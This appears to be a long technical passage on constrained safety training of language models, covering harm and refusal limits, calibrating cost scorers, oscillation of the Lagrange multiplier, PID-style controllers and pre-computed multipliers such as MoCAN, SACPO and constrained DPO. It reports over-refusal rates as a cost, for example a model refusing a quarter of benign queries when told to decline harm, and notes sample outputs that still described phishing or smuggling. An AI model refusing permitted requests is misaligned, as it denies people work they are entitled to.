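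The increase is small in absolute terms. The starting model refused 3% of the 100 queries, and four refusals in 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. Simply instructing the starting model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, about the level the best trained policy reached, but made it refuse 25% of the same queries.

These runs provide little evidence about whether a refusal limit can hold refusals down. In the calibrated runs, true refusals were far below the 10% limit, so its multiplier was at zero and the limit had no effect, as intended. A proper test would need a lower limit, perhaps 2%, or a policy that had started to refuse too much.

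### Fixed weights and tighter limits

Han also compared several harm limits with fixed weights, using Jev's uncalibrated scores, undivided advantages and one seed:

| Setting | Held-out harm | Over-refusal | Harm estimate at end of training | Final λ for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Limit 0.20 | 12.0% | 2.0% | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Limit 0.10 | 7.6% | 3.0% | 0.12 | 1.42 |
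| Limit 0.05 | 6.5% | 3.0% | 0.09 | 3.78 |
| Fixed weight 2 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 0.09 | 2 |
| Fixed weight 1.42 | 12.0% | 4.0% | not given | 1.42 |

As expected, tighter limits led to less harm. The loosest limit stopped affecting training once the policy met it, while λ was still rising under the tightest limit when training stopped.

The fixed weight of 2 did about as well as the limit of 0.10, with a difference well within chance. This agrees with the theory that an adaptive multiplier helps only by finding the right weight. The adaptive run did find it here, since Han took the value of 2 from the peak of λ in that run. The weight did not transfer to the open scorer, where it gave 9.7% harm in one seed, compared with 7.1% for calibrated limits.

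The 12.0% harm at a fixed weight of 1.42 is harder to explain, because λ ended at that value in the adaptive run and the two policies should in theory be similar. One possible reason is that 80 steps are too few for the policy to reach the optimum for any weight, so the higher λ earlier in the adaptive run mattered. The difference could also be due to chance. With the limit at 0.10, harm in the three seeds was 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%, a range larger than the gap between the two fixed weights. Han concludes that the path of λ is the only way to find out which weight works, but one seed per weight is not enough to establish that.

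### How much weight the results can bear

The comparisons behind the 4.8% figure are careful. They use the same prompts for every policy, and they hold up when a second judge is given the image and when a different language model, Llama, provides the labels for the calibration map. But the policy is small, the runs are short, and the paper is a single-author preprint with no sign of peer review. Han also discloses that an AI research agent wrote and ran the experiment code, which makes an independent replication more valuable.

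In the human check, one annotator labeled 200 responses. The judge flagged 72% of the responses that the annotator considered harmful, and the annotator agreed with 81% of the judge's flags. The true harm rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than reported, but correcting for this did not change the ranking of the methods.

A limit of 0.10 also does not mean that harm in use will be 10%. The limit applied to training prompts selected for difficulty, and standard GRPO was already below 10% on the held-out prompts without a limit. In one calibrated run, harm was 3.2% over the last 20 steps, based on labels for every training response. At that rate λ should have been falling by 0.02 to 0.03 per step, so the run had probably not settled.

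It isn't clear how much a multiplier would help larger models. An 8-billion-parameter policy already met the limits before any penalty, so the calibrated multiplier stayed inactive. The uncalibrated multiplier slightly raised that policy's harm, from 3.7% to 4.7%.

### CARGO-VL and abstention

*CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies paired limits to a different problem, answering questions from an image and a text that may contradict each other. Each question comes in four versions, in which both sources are right, only the image is right, only the text is right, or neither is right. The model should answer the first three and abstain on the last. One multiplier limits unsupported answers to 35%, another limits needless abstention to 10%, and a third keeps accuracy within five points of the starting model's.

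The method subtracts the penalties before standardising, the order Girgis and colleagues warn against. It also compares only two attempts at each set of four questions. If the standardisation includes the usual division by the standard deviation, the better attempt always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap. A multiplier can then affect the policy only by changing which attempt scores higher.

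Even so, the adaptive version did much better than fixed penalties. On a separate benchmark of image-text conflicts, it abstained 1.1% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the fixed version, and it also gave fewer unsupported answers on the main test. The difference is large over three seeds, but Jiang and colleagues tried only one pair of fixed penalties, which penalized an unsupported answer three times as heavily as a needless abstention. The fixed version also dropped the accuracy constraint. A better-chosen pair might have closed much of the gap. Neither version addresses harmful requests.

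### A calibration procedure

The following steps extend Han's recipe with a few checks:

1. **Test the advantage formula.** Take one saved group of responses to a harmful prompt and compute the advantages at λ = 0 and λ = 3. If they are identical, leave out the division by the standard deviation or standardise reward and cost separately.

2. **Run the policy once without limits.** Use the training prompts and save responses throughout the run. The open scorer's refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, but its harm bias changed as the policy improved, so responses from the starting model alone are not enough.

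3. **Label a few hundred responses per question.** Two hundred labels measure a rate near 20% to within about 6 points and a rate near 2% to within about 2, so a very low limit needs more. Have people label at least some of them.

4. **Predict the end state.** Subtract the labelled rate from the average score to get b, then compute τ − b. If no policy could achieve a rate that low, the multiplier will saturate. If the policy's rate is already lower, the multiplier will switch off.

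5. **Fit the map on half the labels and check it on the other half.** The mapped average should match the labelled rate to within sampling error.

6. **Use the map only where the level matters.** Apply it to the penalty and to the average that the multiplier reads, and keep raw scores in the basic reward.

7. **Label new responses during the constrained run.** If the mapped average drifts away from the labelled rate, refit the map before changing the limit.

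## Detecting and damping oscillation in the multiplier

The multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, so it can stay high long after the policy has met the harm limit. If a run keeps swinging between too much harm and too much caution, the model it produces depends on when training stops.

### How a cycle develops

Suppose the average cost starts 2 above the limit and falls steadily to the limit over 50 updates. With the additive rule and a step size of 0.04, λ gains about 2 in that time. When the cost reaches the limit, λ is at its highest, so the penalty is strongest just when the policy no longer needs to improve. A full cycle then goes as follows:

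1. The average cost is above the limit and λ rises, which gradually makes the policy safer.
2. The cost crosses the limit with λ at its peak. The policy keeps getting more cautious and starts to refuse borderline requests.
3. The cost is now below the limit and λ falls. To undo the gain of 2, the cost has to stay about as far below the limit, for about as long, as it was above it. Reward suffers in the meantime.
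4. λ drops too low, harmful responses pay again, and the cost climbs back over the limit with λ at its lowest.

The multiplier λ therefore peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in a simulated robot and recognised it from control engineering. It is typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error.

Delays make the oscillation in λ worse. The policy takes many updates to respond to a new λ, and the moving average of cost adds more lag.

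### The smallest example

The same behaviour appears when one player picks x to minimise the product xy and another picks y to maximise it. The solution is x = 0, y = 0. Here x stands for the constraint violation, and y for how far λ is above its correct value. With steps of 0.1, the updates are:

x_new = x − 0.1y

y_new = y + 0.1x

λ rises while there is a violation, and the violation falls while λ is too high. If both players move at the same time, x² + y² grows by exactly 1% per step, so the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step and is 1.64 times as large after 100 steps. The point circles the solution about once every 63 steps, and its distance from the solution grows by 37% each time around.

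If the players alternate, so that y responds to the new x, the point circles forever at nearly the same distance. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) prefer alternating steps because they are more stable and still need only one measurement of the constraint per step.

Adding a quadratic term, 0.25x², changes the first update to x_new = x − 0.1(y + 0.5x). The extra term pulls x towards zero, much as the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, so the point now spirals inwards. But a delay can cancel this effect, as in the last row of the table, where y responds to a moving average of x that keeps 90% of its old value at each step.

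| Version | Long-run change in distance per step | Over 100 steps at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | +0.5% | 1.64 times |
| Alternating steps | none | about the same |
| Simultaneous, with quadratic term | −2.0% | 0.13 times |
| Alternating, with quadratic term | −2.5% | 0.08 times |
| Alternating, with quadratic term and moving average | +0.2% | 1.27 times |

With simultaneous steps, the quadratic term's pull (0.5 here) must also exceed the step size (0.1), or the point still spirals outwards. A KL penalty that stabilises one run may therefore fail to stabilise another with larger steps.

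### Why the last policy matters

Many convergence proofs are about the average of all the points visited. In the alternating version of the xy game, the average after 1,000 steps is within about 0.02 of the solution, but the latest point has not got any closer to it.

A developer releases one model, usually the last. If a run swings evenly between policies with average costs of +3 and −3, the average cost over the run meets a limit of 0, but the final policy may be harmful or far too cautious. Averaging the policies' weights doesn't reliably fix this, because the resulting model doesn't necessarily behave like an average of the originals.

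The guarantee that Du and colleagues prove for Primal-Dual DPO covers only a policy drawn at random from all the training iterations, and part of its error shrinks no faster than the square root of the number of iterations. A last-iterate guarantee, by contrast, ensures that the final policy itself gets close to the solution.

### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the usual update. Write v for the current violation, I for the accumulated violation, and D for the latest increase in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell:

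I_new = max(0, I + v)

λ = max(0, K_P·v + K_I·I_new + K_D·D)

The three constants set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms, which give PID control its name. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule reduces to ordinary integral control.

The proportional term lowers λ as soon as the violation starts to shrink. In this example K_I = 0.1, K_P = 0.5, K_D = 0, and I starts at 5:

| Violation | λ, integral term only | λ, with proportional term |
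|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the xy game, replacing y with y + 0.5x in the update for x has the same effect as the quadratic term. Proportional control can therefore damp the oscillation when the KL penalty is too weak. The integral term is still necessary, because a proportional term alone gives λ = 0 whenever the policy exactly meets the limit. If keeping the policy at the limit required λ = 2, a proportional term alone with K_P = 0.5 would leave a permanent violation of 4.

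The derivative term raises λ when the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still within the limit. This can prevent a violation, but it also makes λ sensitive to noise, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed both new terms.

In Safety Gym, the ordinary update produced oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation across a wide range of integral step sizes (K_I) and kept returns high. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but it lowered the return because the multiplier λ kept jumping between extremes. Slowing λ down therefore does not always help, since a slow λ lets a large violation build up before the penalty takes effect.

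These experiments measured violations throughout training, which matters for a robot that can damage itself while learning. Users normally don't see the responses a language model produces during training, so temporary violations matter less than whether the final policy satisfies the constraint.

If a new reward model's scores are ten times as large, the correct λ is ten times as large too, and all the controller's settings need to change with it. Stooke and colleagues also addressed this problem, by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training was then almost identical when they multiplied a robot task's rewards by 0.1 or 10.

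### The 2024 PI controller

Sohrabi and colleagues drop the derivative term and smooth the proportional one. Their controller, νPI, keeps a moving average m of the violation:

m_new = ν·m + (1 − ν)·v

λ_new = max(0, λ + κ_i·v + κ_p·(m_new − m))

With ν = 0 there is no smoothing. If κ_i = 0.1 and κ_p = 0.5, λ falls when the violation shrinks by more than a sixth in one step, even though the policy is still over the limit. If the violation is growing, λ rises faster than under the ordinary rule.

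Momentum, a standard way to speed up neural network training, is a poor choice for λ. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary positive momentum is equivalent to νPI with a negative κ_p, so it raises λ more strongly when the violation is shrinking and less strongly when the violation is growing. A developer should therefore check both the optimiser and the learning rate that the code uses for λ.

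In a sparsity test of νPI, an image classifier had to keep no more than 30% of the weights in each layer. Ordinary multiplier updates removed more weights than necessary, leaving every layer between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With νPI, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy rose to 86.2%. Removing too many weights sacrifices accuracy for unneeded sparsity, much as over-refusal sacrifices helpfulness for more harmlessness than the limit requires.

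In another test, which trained a classifier under ten fairness constraints, the ordinary update already worked well, but noise made νPI unstable without smoothing. With smoothing (ν = 0.99), νPI reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for the ordinary update. Both ended with a maximum violation of about 1.7%.

The noise is probably worse in language-model training. In the earlier example, an average over 128 responses had a standard error of about 0.35, and a κ_p of 1 would pass all of that noise to λ. Setting ν = 0.9 reduces the proportional term's noise to about 0.08 but adds some delay.

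To tune the controller, Sohrabi and colleagues suggest starting with a large κ_p and trying several values of κ_i around a step size that works for the ordinary rule. Too large a κ_p leaves the policy short of the limit. They also compared νPI with dual restarts, which reset λ to zero as soon as the policy is strictly within the limit. Restarts worked fairly well for sparsity but are risky when the cost estimate is noisy, because a single batch with a misleadingly low estimate can remove the penalty.

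### Optimistic updates

A February 2026 paper by Li, Ju and Shroff, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, applies a related idea to language models. An optimistic update predicts where the other variable is going and responds to the prediction. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Starting from the current policy, compute a predicted policy using the previous predicted λ.
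2. Starting from the current λ, compute a predicted λ using the violation of the previous predicted policy.
3. Return to the current policy and update it using the new predicted λ.
4. Return to the current λ and update it using the violation of the new predicted policy.

Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges if the policy can represent any probability distribution. They bound the sum of the KL divergence between the optimal and current policies and the squared error in λ, and this bound shrinks by a constant factor at each iteration. The proof assumes that some policy is strictly within every limit, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability.

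A neural network cannot represent every distribution or calculate its updates exactly. For this case, the theorem guarantees convergence to a region around the solution. It also assumes that small changes in the network's parameters cause small changes in its log-probabilities. The size of the region depends on the errors in the updates and on the minimum response probability, which is tiny for text. Even a 100-token response in which every token has a 50% chance has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the theorem may guarantee little for a real language model.

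The version they trained is much simpler than the four steps. It uses PPO for the policy and changes only the update to ln λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·(2g_t − g_(t−1))

Here g is the ordinary gradient, which is positive while the policy exceeds the limit. If g falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the bracket is −0.1 and λ falls, although the policy still exceeds the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues show that this kind of one-sided extrapolation is a PI controller with equal proportional and integral constants. In the xy game with alternating steps of 0.1, this extrapolation shrinks the distance by 0.5% per step, while a proportional constant of 0.5 shrinks it by 2.5%.

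Li and colleagues motivate the method with a product like xy, which they say implies that ordinary updates may fail even with a KL penalty. But their example has no quadratic term, and adding one to the xy game can make ordinary updates converge. In their second example, which does have a KL penalty, a policy chooses between two responses and may give the higher-reward one at most 30% of the time, the same rate as the reference model. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method oscillated and the optimistic one converged.

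That failure seems to depend on the order of the updates. Near the solution, each simultaneous step of this size increases the distance to the solution by about 2.2%, but each alternating step reduces it by about 1.5%. Safe RLHF updates λ after the policy, so its loop is closer to the alternating case, apart from the delay that its moving average adds.

In the language-model experiment, Li and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They deliberately chose step sizes that would destabilise the ordinary method. The policy's learning rate was about five times Safe RLHF's, and the multiplier's step size of 0.5 was more than twelve times the largest that Dai and colleagues used. The optimistic version met the cost limit and finished with better reward and safety scores than the ordinary method. This is evidence that extrapolation helps at large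 step sizes, but the experiment didn't compare the methods at ordinary step sizes, and the training plots show reward and cost rather than λ.

### What the language-model runs show

Warnings about oscillation are common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that primal-dual learning "can oscillate" and recommends PID control, citing Stooke and colleagues. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for training models to write adversarial prompts, warns that a badly chosen learning rate makes λ oscillate severely, though the constraint in that benchmark limits gibberish rather than harm.

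The published curves for harm limits are less dramatic. In the Safe RLHF and Safe RLHF-V runs already described, λ eventually fell.

Du and colleagues plot λ for the 20-step adaptive run of Primal-Dual DPO, which used a λ step size of 0.5. They report that λ rose while the cost exceeded the threshold and fell once the cost dropped below it. In a run this short, a single rise and fall could be either a normal approach to the limit or the start of an oscillation. The window used to estimate cost would also cover eight of the 20 steps.

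*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* describes a test on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 10,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data. The paper plots the whole training objective, which is a score for unhelpfulness plus λ times the harm cost. The objective fell during training, but this doesn't show that λ was stable, because a falling λ can lower the objective by itself when the harm cost is positive.

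The paper's convergence theorem doesn't cover an ordinary Lagrangian either, because it requires the objective to curve downwards in λ and a Lagrangian is linear in λ. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is largest with λ at its ceiling if the policy exceeds the limit, and with λ at zero if the policy is below it. Subtracting (μ/2)·λ² would add the required curvature, but the policy would then settle μ·λ above the limit, which is 0.1 when μ = 0.05 and λ = 2.

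None of these language-model runs shows sustained oscillation in λ, but most are too short compared with a plausible cycle to rule it out. If each extra unit of λ lowers the average cost by an amount a per policy update, and α is the additive step size, one cycle takes about 2π/√(a·α) updates. With a = 0.02 and α = 0.04, that is about 222 updates, so Safe RLHF's plot of about 300 steps would contain little more than one cycle. The reasons to expect oscillation in harm-limited language models still come mainly from theory, control tasks and one deliberately unstable comparison.

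### Diagnosing a run

One peak in λ is normal, so a developer needs to see at least two to identify an oscillation. During this time, the developer should hold the policy's learning rate constant and measure cost on a fixed set of prompts. If the swings shrink over time, the run is settling and may only need more time. If they stay the same size or grow, the updates need to change.

Branching from a saved checkpoint and halving the step size of λ can also help identify the cause of an oscillation. If feedback between λ and the policy is causing it, the cycle should become about 1.4 times as long. If the cycle length doesn't change, the cause is probably something else, such as training data that alternates between blocks of hostile and ordinary prompts.

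| λ | Average cost | Reward | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swings regularly, peaking a quarter-cycle after cost | Swings around τ | Dips after each peak in λ | Too little damping or too much delay | Shorten the moving average, then add a proportional term |
| Swings widen until λ hits its floor or ceiling | Swings widen | Unstable | Steps too large | Reduce both step sizes and alternate the updates |
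| One high peak, then a slow fall | Far below τ for a long time | Low, then recovers | Large build-up of early violations | Add a proportional term or lower the ceiling on λ |
| Jumps from batch to batch | Noisy but level | Noisy or slow to improve | Proportional or derivative term amplifying noise | Use larger batches or more smoothing |
| Keeps climbing | Level, above τ | Level or falling | Infeasible limit, biased scorer or cancelled multiplier | Check feasibility, calibration and the advantage formula |
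| Near zero | Below τ | Rising or steady | Limit not binding | Leave λ alone, and tighten τ only if human labels show too much harm |
| Near zero | Above τ | Rising | λ stuck under the logarithmic rule, or a sign error | Add a floor to λ and check the sign |
| Swings with the same period at any step size | Swings | Swings | Order of the training prompts | Shuffle the prompts |

The remedies in the first three rows keep λ in the feedback loop. Pandit and colleagues avoid the loop by applying a fixed penalty only while the average cost exceeds the limit. Other methods avoid it by calculating λ before training.

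A developer can still use an oscillating run by averaging λ over one or more complete cycles, fixing it at that average and continuing to train the policy. This is better than saving a checkpoint as the cost crosses τ, which will meet the limit but catches λ at its highest or lowest, so the policy probably doesn't offer the best reward available. In the xy game, the average of y over a full lap is close to its correct value of zero, even though y never settles. Fixing λ also ends the feedback between λ and the policy, so the policy can approach the optimum for a single weight. The developer then needs to check the cost again, because an average over a few uneven cycles may be slightly off.

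## Computing the multiplier before training

Adjusting λ during training takes many policy updates, and a badly tuned run can oscillate. Huang and colleagues instead find λ first, then train the policy once with λ fixed. They can do this because the formula for the optimal policy predicts the average cost at any λ from the reference model's responses alone.

### The dual function

For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach:

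D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

This is the dual function, and the correct multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimises it. Finding D(λ) might seem to require training a new policy for every λ, but the KL penalty gives an exact answer. With its rescaling factor written out, the optimal policy is:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r − λc)/β)/Z_λ(x)

Here Z_λ(x) equals the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's responses to x. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives:

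r − λc − β·log(π_λ/π_ref) = β·log Z_λ(x)

The left-hand side is a response's reward minus its harm penalty and KL charge. The right-hand side is the same for every response to the prompt, so it is also the average over responses. Averaging over prompts and adding back the λτ term from the Lagrangian gives:

D(λ) = β·E_x[log Z_λ(x)] + λτ

This expression contains only the reference model, the two scores and the threshold.

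D is also convex, so a search that moves downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global minimum. For any single policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope τ − E[c]. D(λ) is the highest of these lines at each λ, and the highest of a set of straight lines never curves downwards. (An appendix in the paper calls D the minimum of the lines, which would make it concave, but the result is correct.)

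The slope of D at λ is τ − E[c], with the average cost taken under π_λ. In the three-response example used to compare thresholds, with β = 1 and τ = −2, the values are:

| λ | Average cost under π_λ | D(λ) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | 2.57 | −4.58 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 1.58 | −1.90 |
| 0.589 | −2.00 | 1.34 | 0 |
| 1 | −3.18 | 1.61 | 1.18 |

A negative slope means the policy exceeds the limit and λ should rise. At D's minimum, the policy exactly meets the limit and D equals the best achievable objective. If the slope is already positive at λ = 0, the limit does not bind and the correct multiplier is zero.

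The curvature of D is the variance of cost within a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. In the example, the curvature is about 4.1 at the minimum, so an error of 0.1 in λ changes the average cost by about 0.4. A smaller β can make the average cost more sensitive to errors in λ.

### Estimating the slope without training

The slope depends on the average cost of a policy that doesn't exist yet, but reweighting the reference model's responses gives an estimate. For n sampled responses to one prompt, the weights are:

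w_i = exp((r_i − λc_i)/β)/Σ_j exp((r_j − λc_j)/β)

The estimated cost for that prompt is Σ w_i·c_i, and averaging this over prompts gives an estimate of the cost of π_λ. A new λ changes only the weights, so the developer can reuse the same scored responses for any λ, threshold or β.

Huang and colleagues call the full method MoCAN. It has two stages, computing λ (steps 1–3) and training the policy (steps 4–5):

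1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference model.
2. Score every response with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Minimise D by gradient descent, resetting λ to zero if it goes negative. With one constraint this is a search over a single number.
4. Take pairs of responses and compute r − λc for each response. Choose the preferred response at random, with the Bradley–Terry probability for the gap between the two scores.
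5. Train the policy on these artificial preferences with DPO.

The last stage could also use PPO, with r − λc as the reward. Huang and colleagues chose DPO because they consider reinforcement learning less stable and more sensitive to its settings.

### How well the predictions held up

For the main test, Huang and colleagues drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts in a PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The reference model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, the scores came from Safe RLHF's first reward and cost models, and β was 0.1. They computed λ for eight margins below the reference model's average cost and trained a policy for each:

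| λ | Predicted reduction in cost | 95% interval for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the interval, one of them on its edge. In the other two, at λ = 0.50 and 0.90, the policy was slightly safer than predicted. This is impressive for a calculation that uses no trained policy. But the same cost model made the predictions, labelled the training pairs and scored the finished policies, so the test shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't show whether human readers would find the responses safer.

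As a separate check, GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's responses with the reference model's. For any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN had the highest safety win rate of the methods tested, which included plain DPO and the first-round Safe RLHF model. The published samples are more mixed. The MoCAN policy with λ = 2 responded to a request for help with a phishing email by stating that this is illegal and then describing the features that make such emails convincing.

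Training each policy with MoCAN took about 15 hours on one 48 GB graphics card. Huang and colleagues estimate that Safe RLHF would take 40 to 60 hours, scaling up from the 20 hours that Moskovitz and colleagues reported. The estimate is rough because those runs trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, and because MoCAN trained only small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights.

### Where the shortcut fails

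The estimate can use only responses the reference model produced. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the computed λ was too high, especially for large margins. The number of prompts mattered less, and λ stabilized at around 600 prompts.

In the three-response example, suppose the reference model refuses once in 1,000 responses instead of once in ten. For 88% of prompts, a sample of 128 responses then contains no refusal, so the estimated cost cannot fall below −2, the cost of a safe answer, however large λ becomes. Even if the remaining 12% reach −5, the average is only −2.36. A search with τ = −3 would therefore raise λ without end, although a policy that refused more often could meet the limit.

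A small β makes this worse. At β = 0.1, a one-point advantage in r − λc multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so one or two of the 128 responses may determine the estimate for a prompt. The effective number of responses behind the estimate is 1/Σw_i². Four responses with net scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.0 count as about 3.6 responses at β = 1 but only 1.7 at β = 0.1.

The second weakness is that π_λ is an ideal policy, which a trained network only approximates. DPO would recover π_λ given unlimited data and a network able to represent any policy, but MoCAN's policies were trained on about 27,000 pairs. For the three largest margins, the midpoint of the measured interval was 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, while for four of the five smaller margins it was 0.2 to 0.4 above. These gaps are small, but the one-shot procedure would not correct a large one, because λ is fixed before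 anyone measures the policy's cost.

If the trained model misses the threshold, the developer can adjust the threshold by the size of the miss, recompute λ and train again. Du and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Zhang and others that extends the one-shot method to several rounds and analyses the gap caused by the network's limits.

Errors in the cost model also matter more as the policy moves away from the reference model. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the cost difference between two reference responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the true reduction in cost falls short of the required margin by at most:

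(ε/√2)·(1 + √E_ref[(π/π_ref)²])

This is 1.4ε for a policy identical to the reference model and 7.8ε for one that spreads its probability evenly over a hundredth of the reference model's responses. The matching guarantee for reward assumes that the true optimal policy also meets the limit under the learned cost model, an assumption that Du and colleagues say is hard to verify.

### Using preferences alone

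A developer without reward and cost models can use PECAN, a second method from Huang and colleagues. It starts by training two policies with DPO, one on helpfulness preferences and one on safety preferences. Each trained policy then serves as a scorer, because the DPO formula can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

Here π_r is the policy trained for helpfulness. The safety policy gives a safety score in the same way. The unknown term shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so it does not affect comparisons between those responses or a limit expressed as a margin.

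The rest follows MoCAN, with these log-ratios in place of the two scores. PECAN therefore avoids separate scoring models but trains three language models in total. In the GPT-4 Turbo comparison it did slightly worse than MoCAN, and Huang and colleagues found that the log-ratios predicted human preferences less reliably than the scoring models did. They did not test whether PECAN met its margins. Some of PECAN's published responses are garbled. In one, a user who wants to punch a colleague gets a sentence that appears to advise against resolving the dispute peacefully, although the rest of the response recommends talking.

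### Other routes through DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduced constrained DPO, which also trains on pairs relabelled with r − λc but finds λ by repeated training. Each iteration relabels 15,000 pairs using the current λ, runs DPO, estimates the new policy's cost from four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and changes λ by 0.04 times the violation. After 15 iterations, the developer keeps the policy with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit.

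This takes a lot of compute, but it measures trained policies instead of ideal ones. As Huang and colleagues point out, the printed update has no floor at zero, so λ could become negative and reward harm when the limit doesn't bind. The relabelling also always marks the response with the higher net score as preferred, whereas under the Bradley–Terry rule a response that leads by 0.1 points would win only 52.5% of the time. The theory linking λ to the trained policy therefore no longer holds exactly.

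Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of zero, and λ settled near 0.4. The Safe RLHF reward and cost models used in training also scored the results, on five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts:

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
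| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |

The λ = 0.4 policy met the limit with much more reward than Safe RLHF's policy, but its average cost was 11 points higher, so the two were not equally safe. Safe RLHF also started from a different model, Alpaca-7B. The λ = 1 policy is a closer match to Safe RLHF's, with 2.5 points more reward and 2.2 points more cost. Although the λ = 0.4 policy met the limit, it still gave many harmful responses. Its cost averaged −0.58 with a standard deviation of 16.7, so close to half its responses would have a positive cost if the distribution were roughly symmetrical. One published response explains how to smuggle goods across a border.

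Stepwise alignment, or SACPO, splits the work into two trainings. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), which lets them rewrite the optimal policy as:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x)·exp(−λ·c(x, y)/β)

The developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, with KL coefficient β, and then train the resulting policy for safety, using that policy as the new reference model and β/λ as the KL coefficient. The two datasets need not share prompts, and each step can use a different algorithm. In theory, the order of the two steps doesn't affect the final policy.

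Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for β/λ in SACPO and compared the resulting policies, rather than computing λ. Their variant P-SACPO, which takes less compute, trains one policy for helpfulness, retrains it for safety with a deliberately large λ, and then averages the two networks' weights in different proportions. This has some theoretical support, because averaging the two policies' log-probabilities (and rescaling) would give exactly the optimal policy for an intermediate λ. But averaging weights is a different operation, so P-SACPO is a heuristic that needs checking on each model.

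The main experiments used Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF data, with GPT-4 as the judge. When both steps used DPO, SACPO policies beat Safe RLHF's on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies that used another algorithm, KTO, for the safety step did much worse. The test had 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 hostile ones for harmlessness, so a win rate could easily be off by ten points. Separate sets made sense because Wachi and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 rated safe policies as more helpful on hostile prompts than people did.

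Primal-Dual DPO also begins with a policy trained for helpfulness. Du and colleagues then rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to express cost in terms of π_r and the policy being trained, and fit it to the safety preferences. For one pair, with y_w the more harmful response, the loss simplifies to:

−log σ((β/λ)·[log(π(y_l|x)/π_r(y_l|x)) − log(π(y_w|x)/π_r(y_w|x))])

This is the same loss as SACPO's safety step with DPO. Primal-Dual DPO updates λ between training runs, while SACPO needs someone to choose it.

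In experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, Du and colleagues report better results than SACPO and results comparable to P-SACPO's. Their results were much less consistent in the threshold tests. They count only two trained models, the helpful policy and the final one, compared with three for methods that need a reward model and a cost model, but they leave out the cost model they used to update λ.

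| Method | What it needs | How it obtains λ | Language models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | Reward model and cost model | Computes it from reference samples | One |
| PECAN | Both kinds of preference pairs | Computes it from reference samples | Three |
| Constrained DPO | Reward model and cost model | Updates it after each DPO run | One per update |
| SACPO | Helpfulness and safety data | Tries several values | One, plus one per value |
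| P-SACPO | Helpfulness and safety data | Tries several mixtures of two networks | Two |
| Primal-Dual DPO | Both kinds of preference pairs and a cost estimate | Updates it between safety trainings | One, plus one per update |

### Applying the multiplier during generation

A developer who has computed λ can skip policy training. LARA, the July 2026 method from Chittepu and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the multiplier while the model generates. No network has to learn π_λ, so the gap between the ideal policy and a trained one doesn't arise. To change the threshold, the developer can compute a new λ without retraining.

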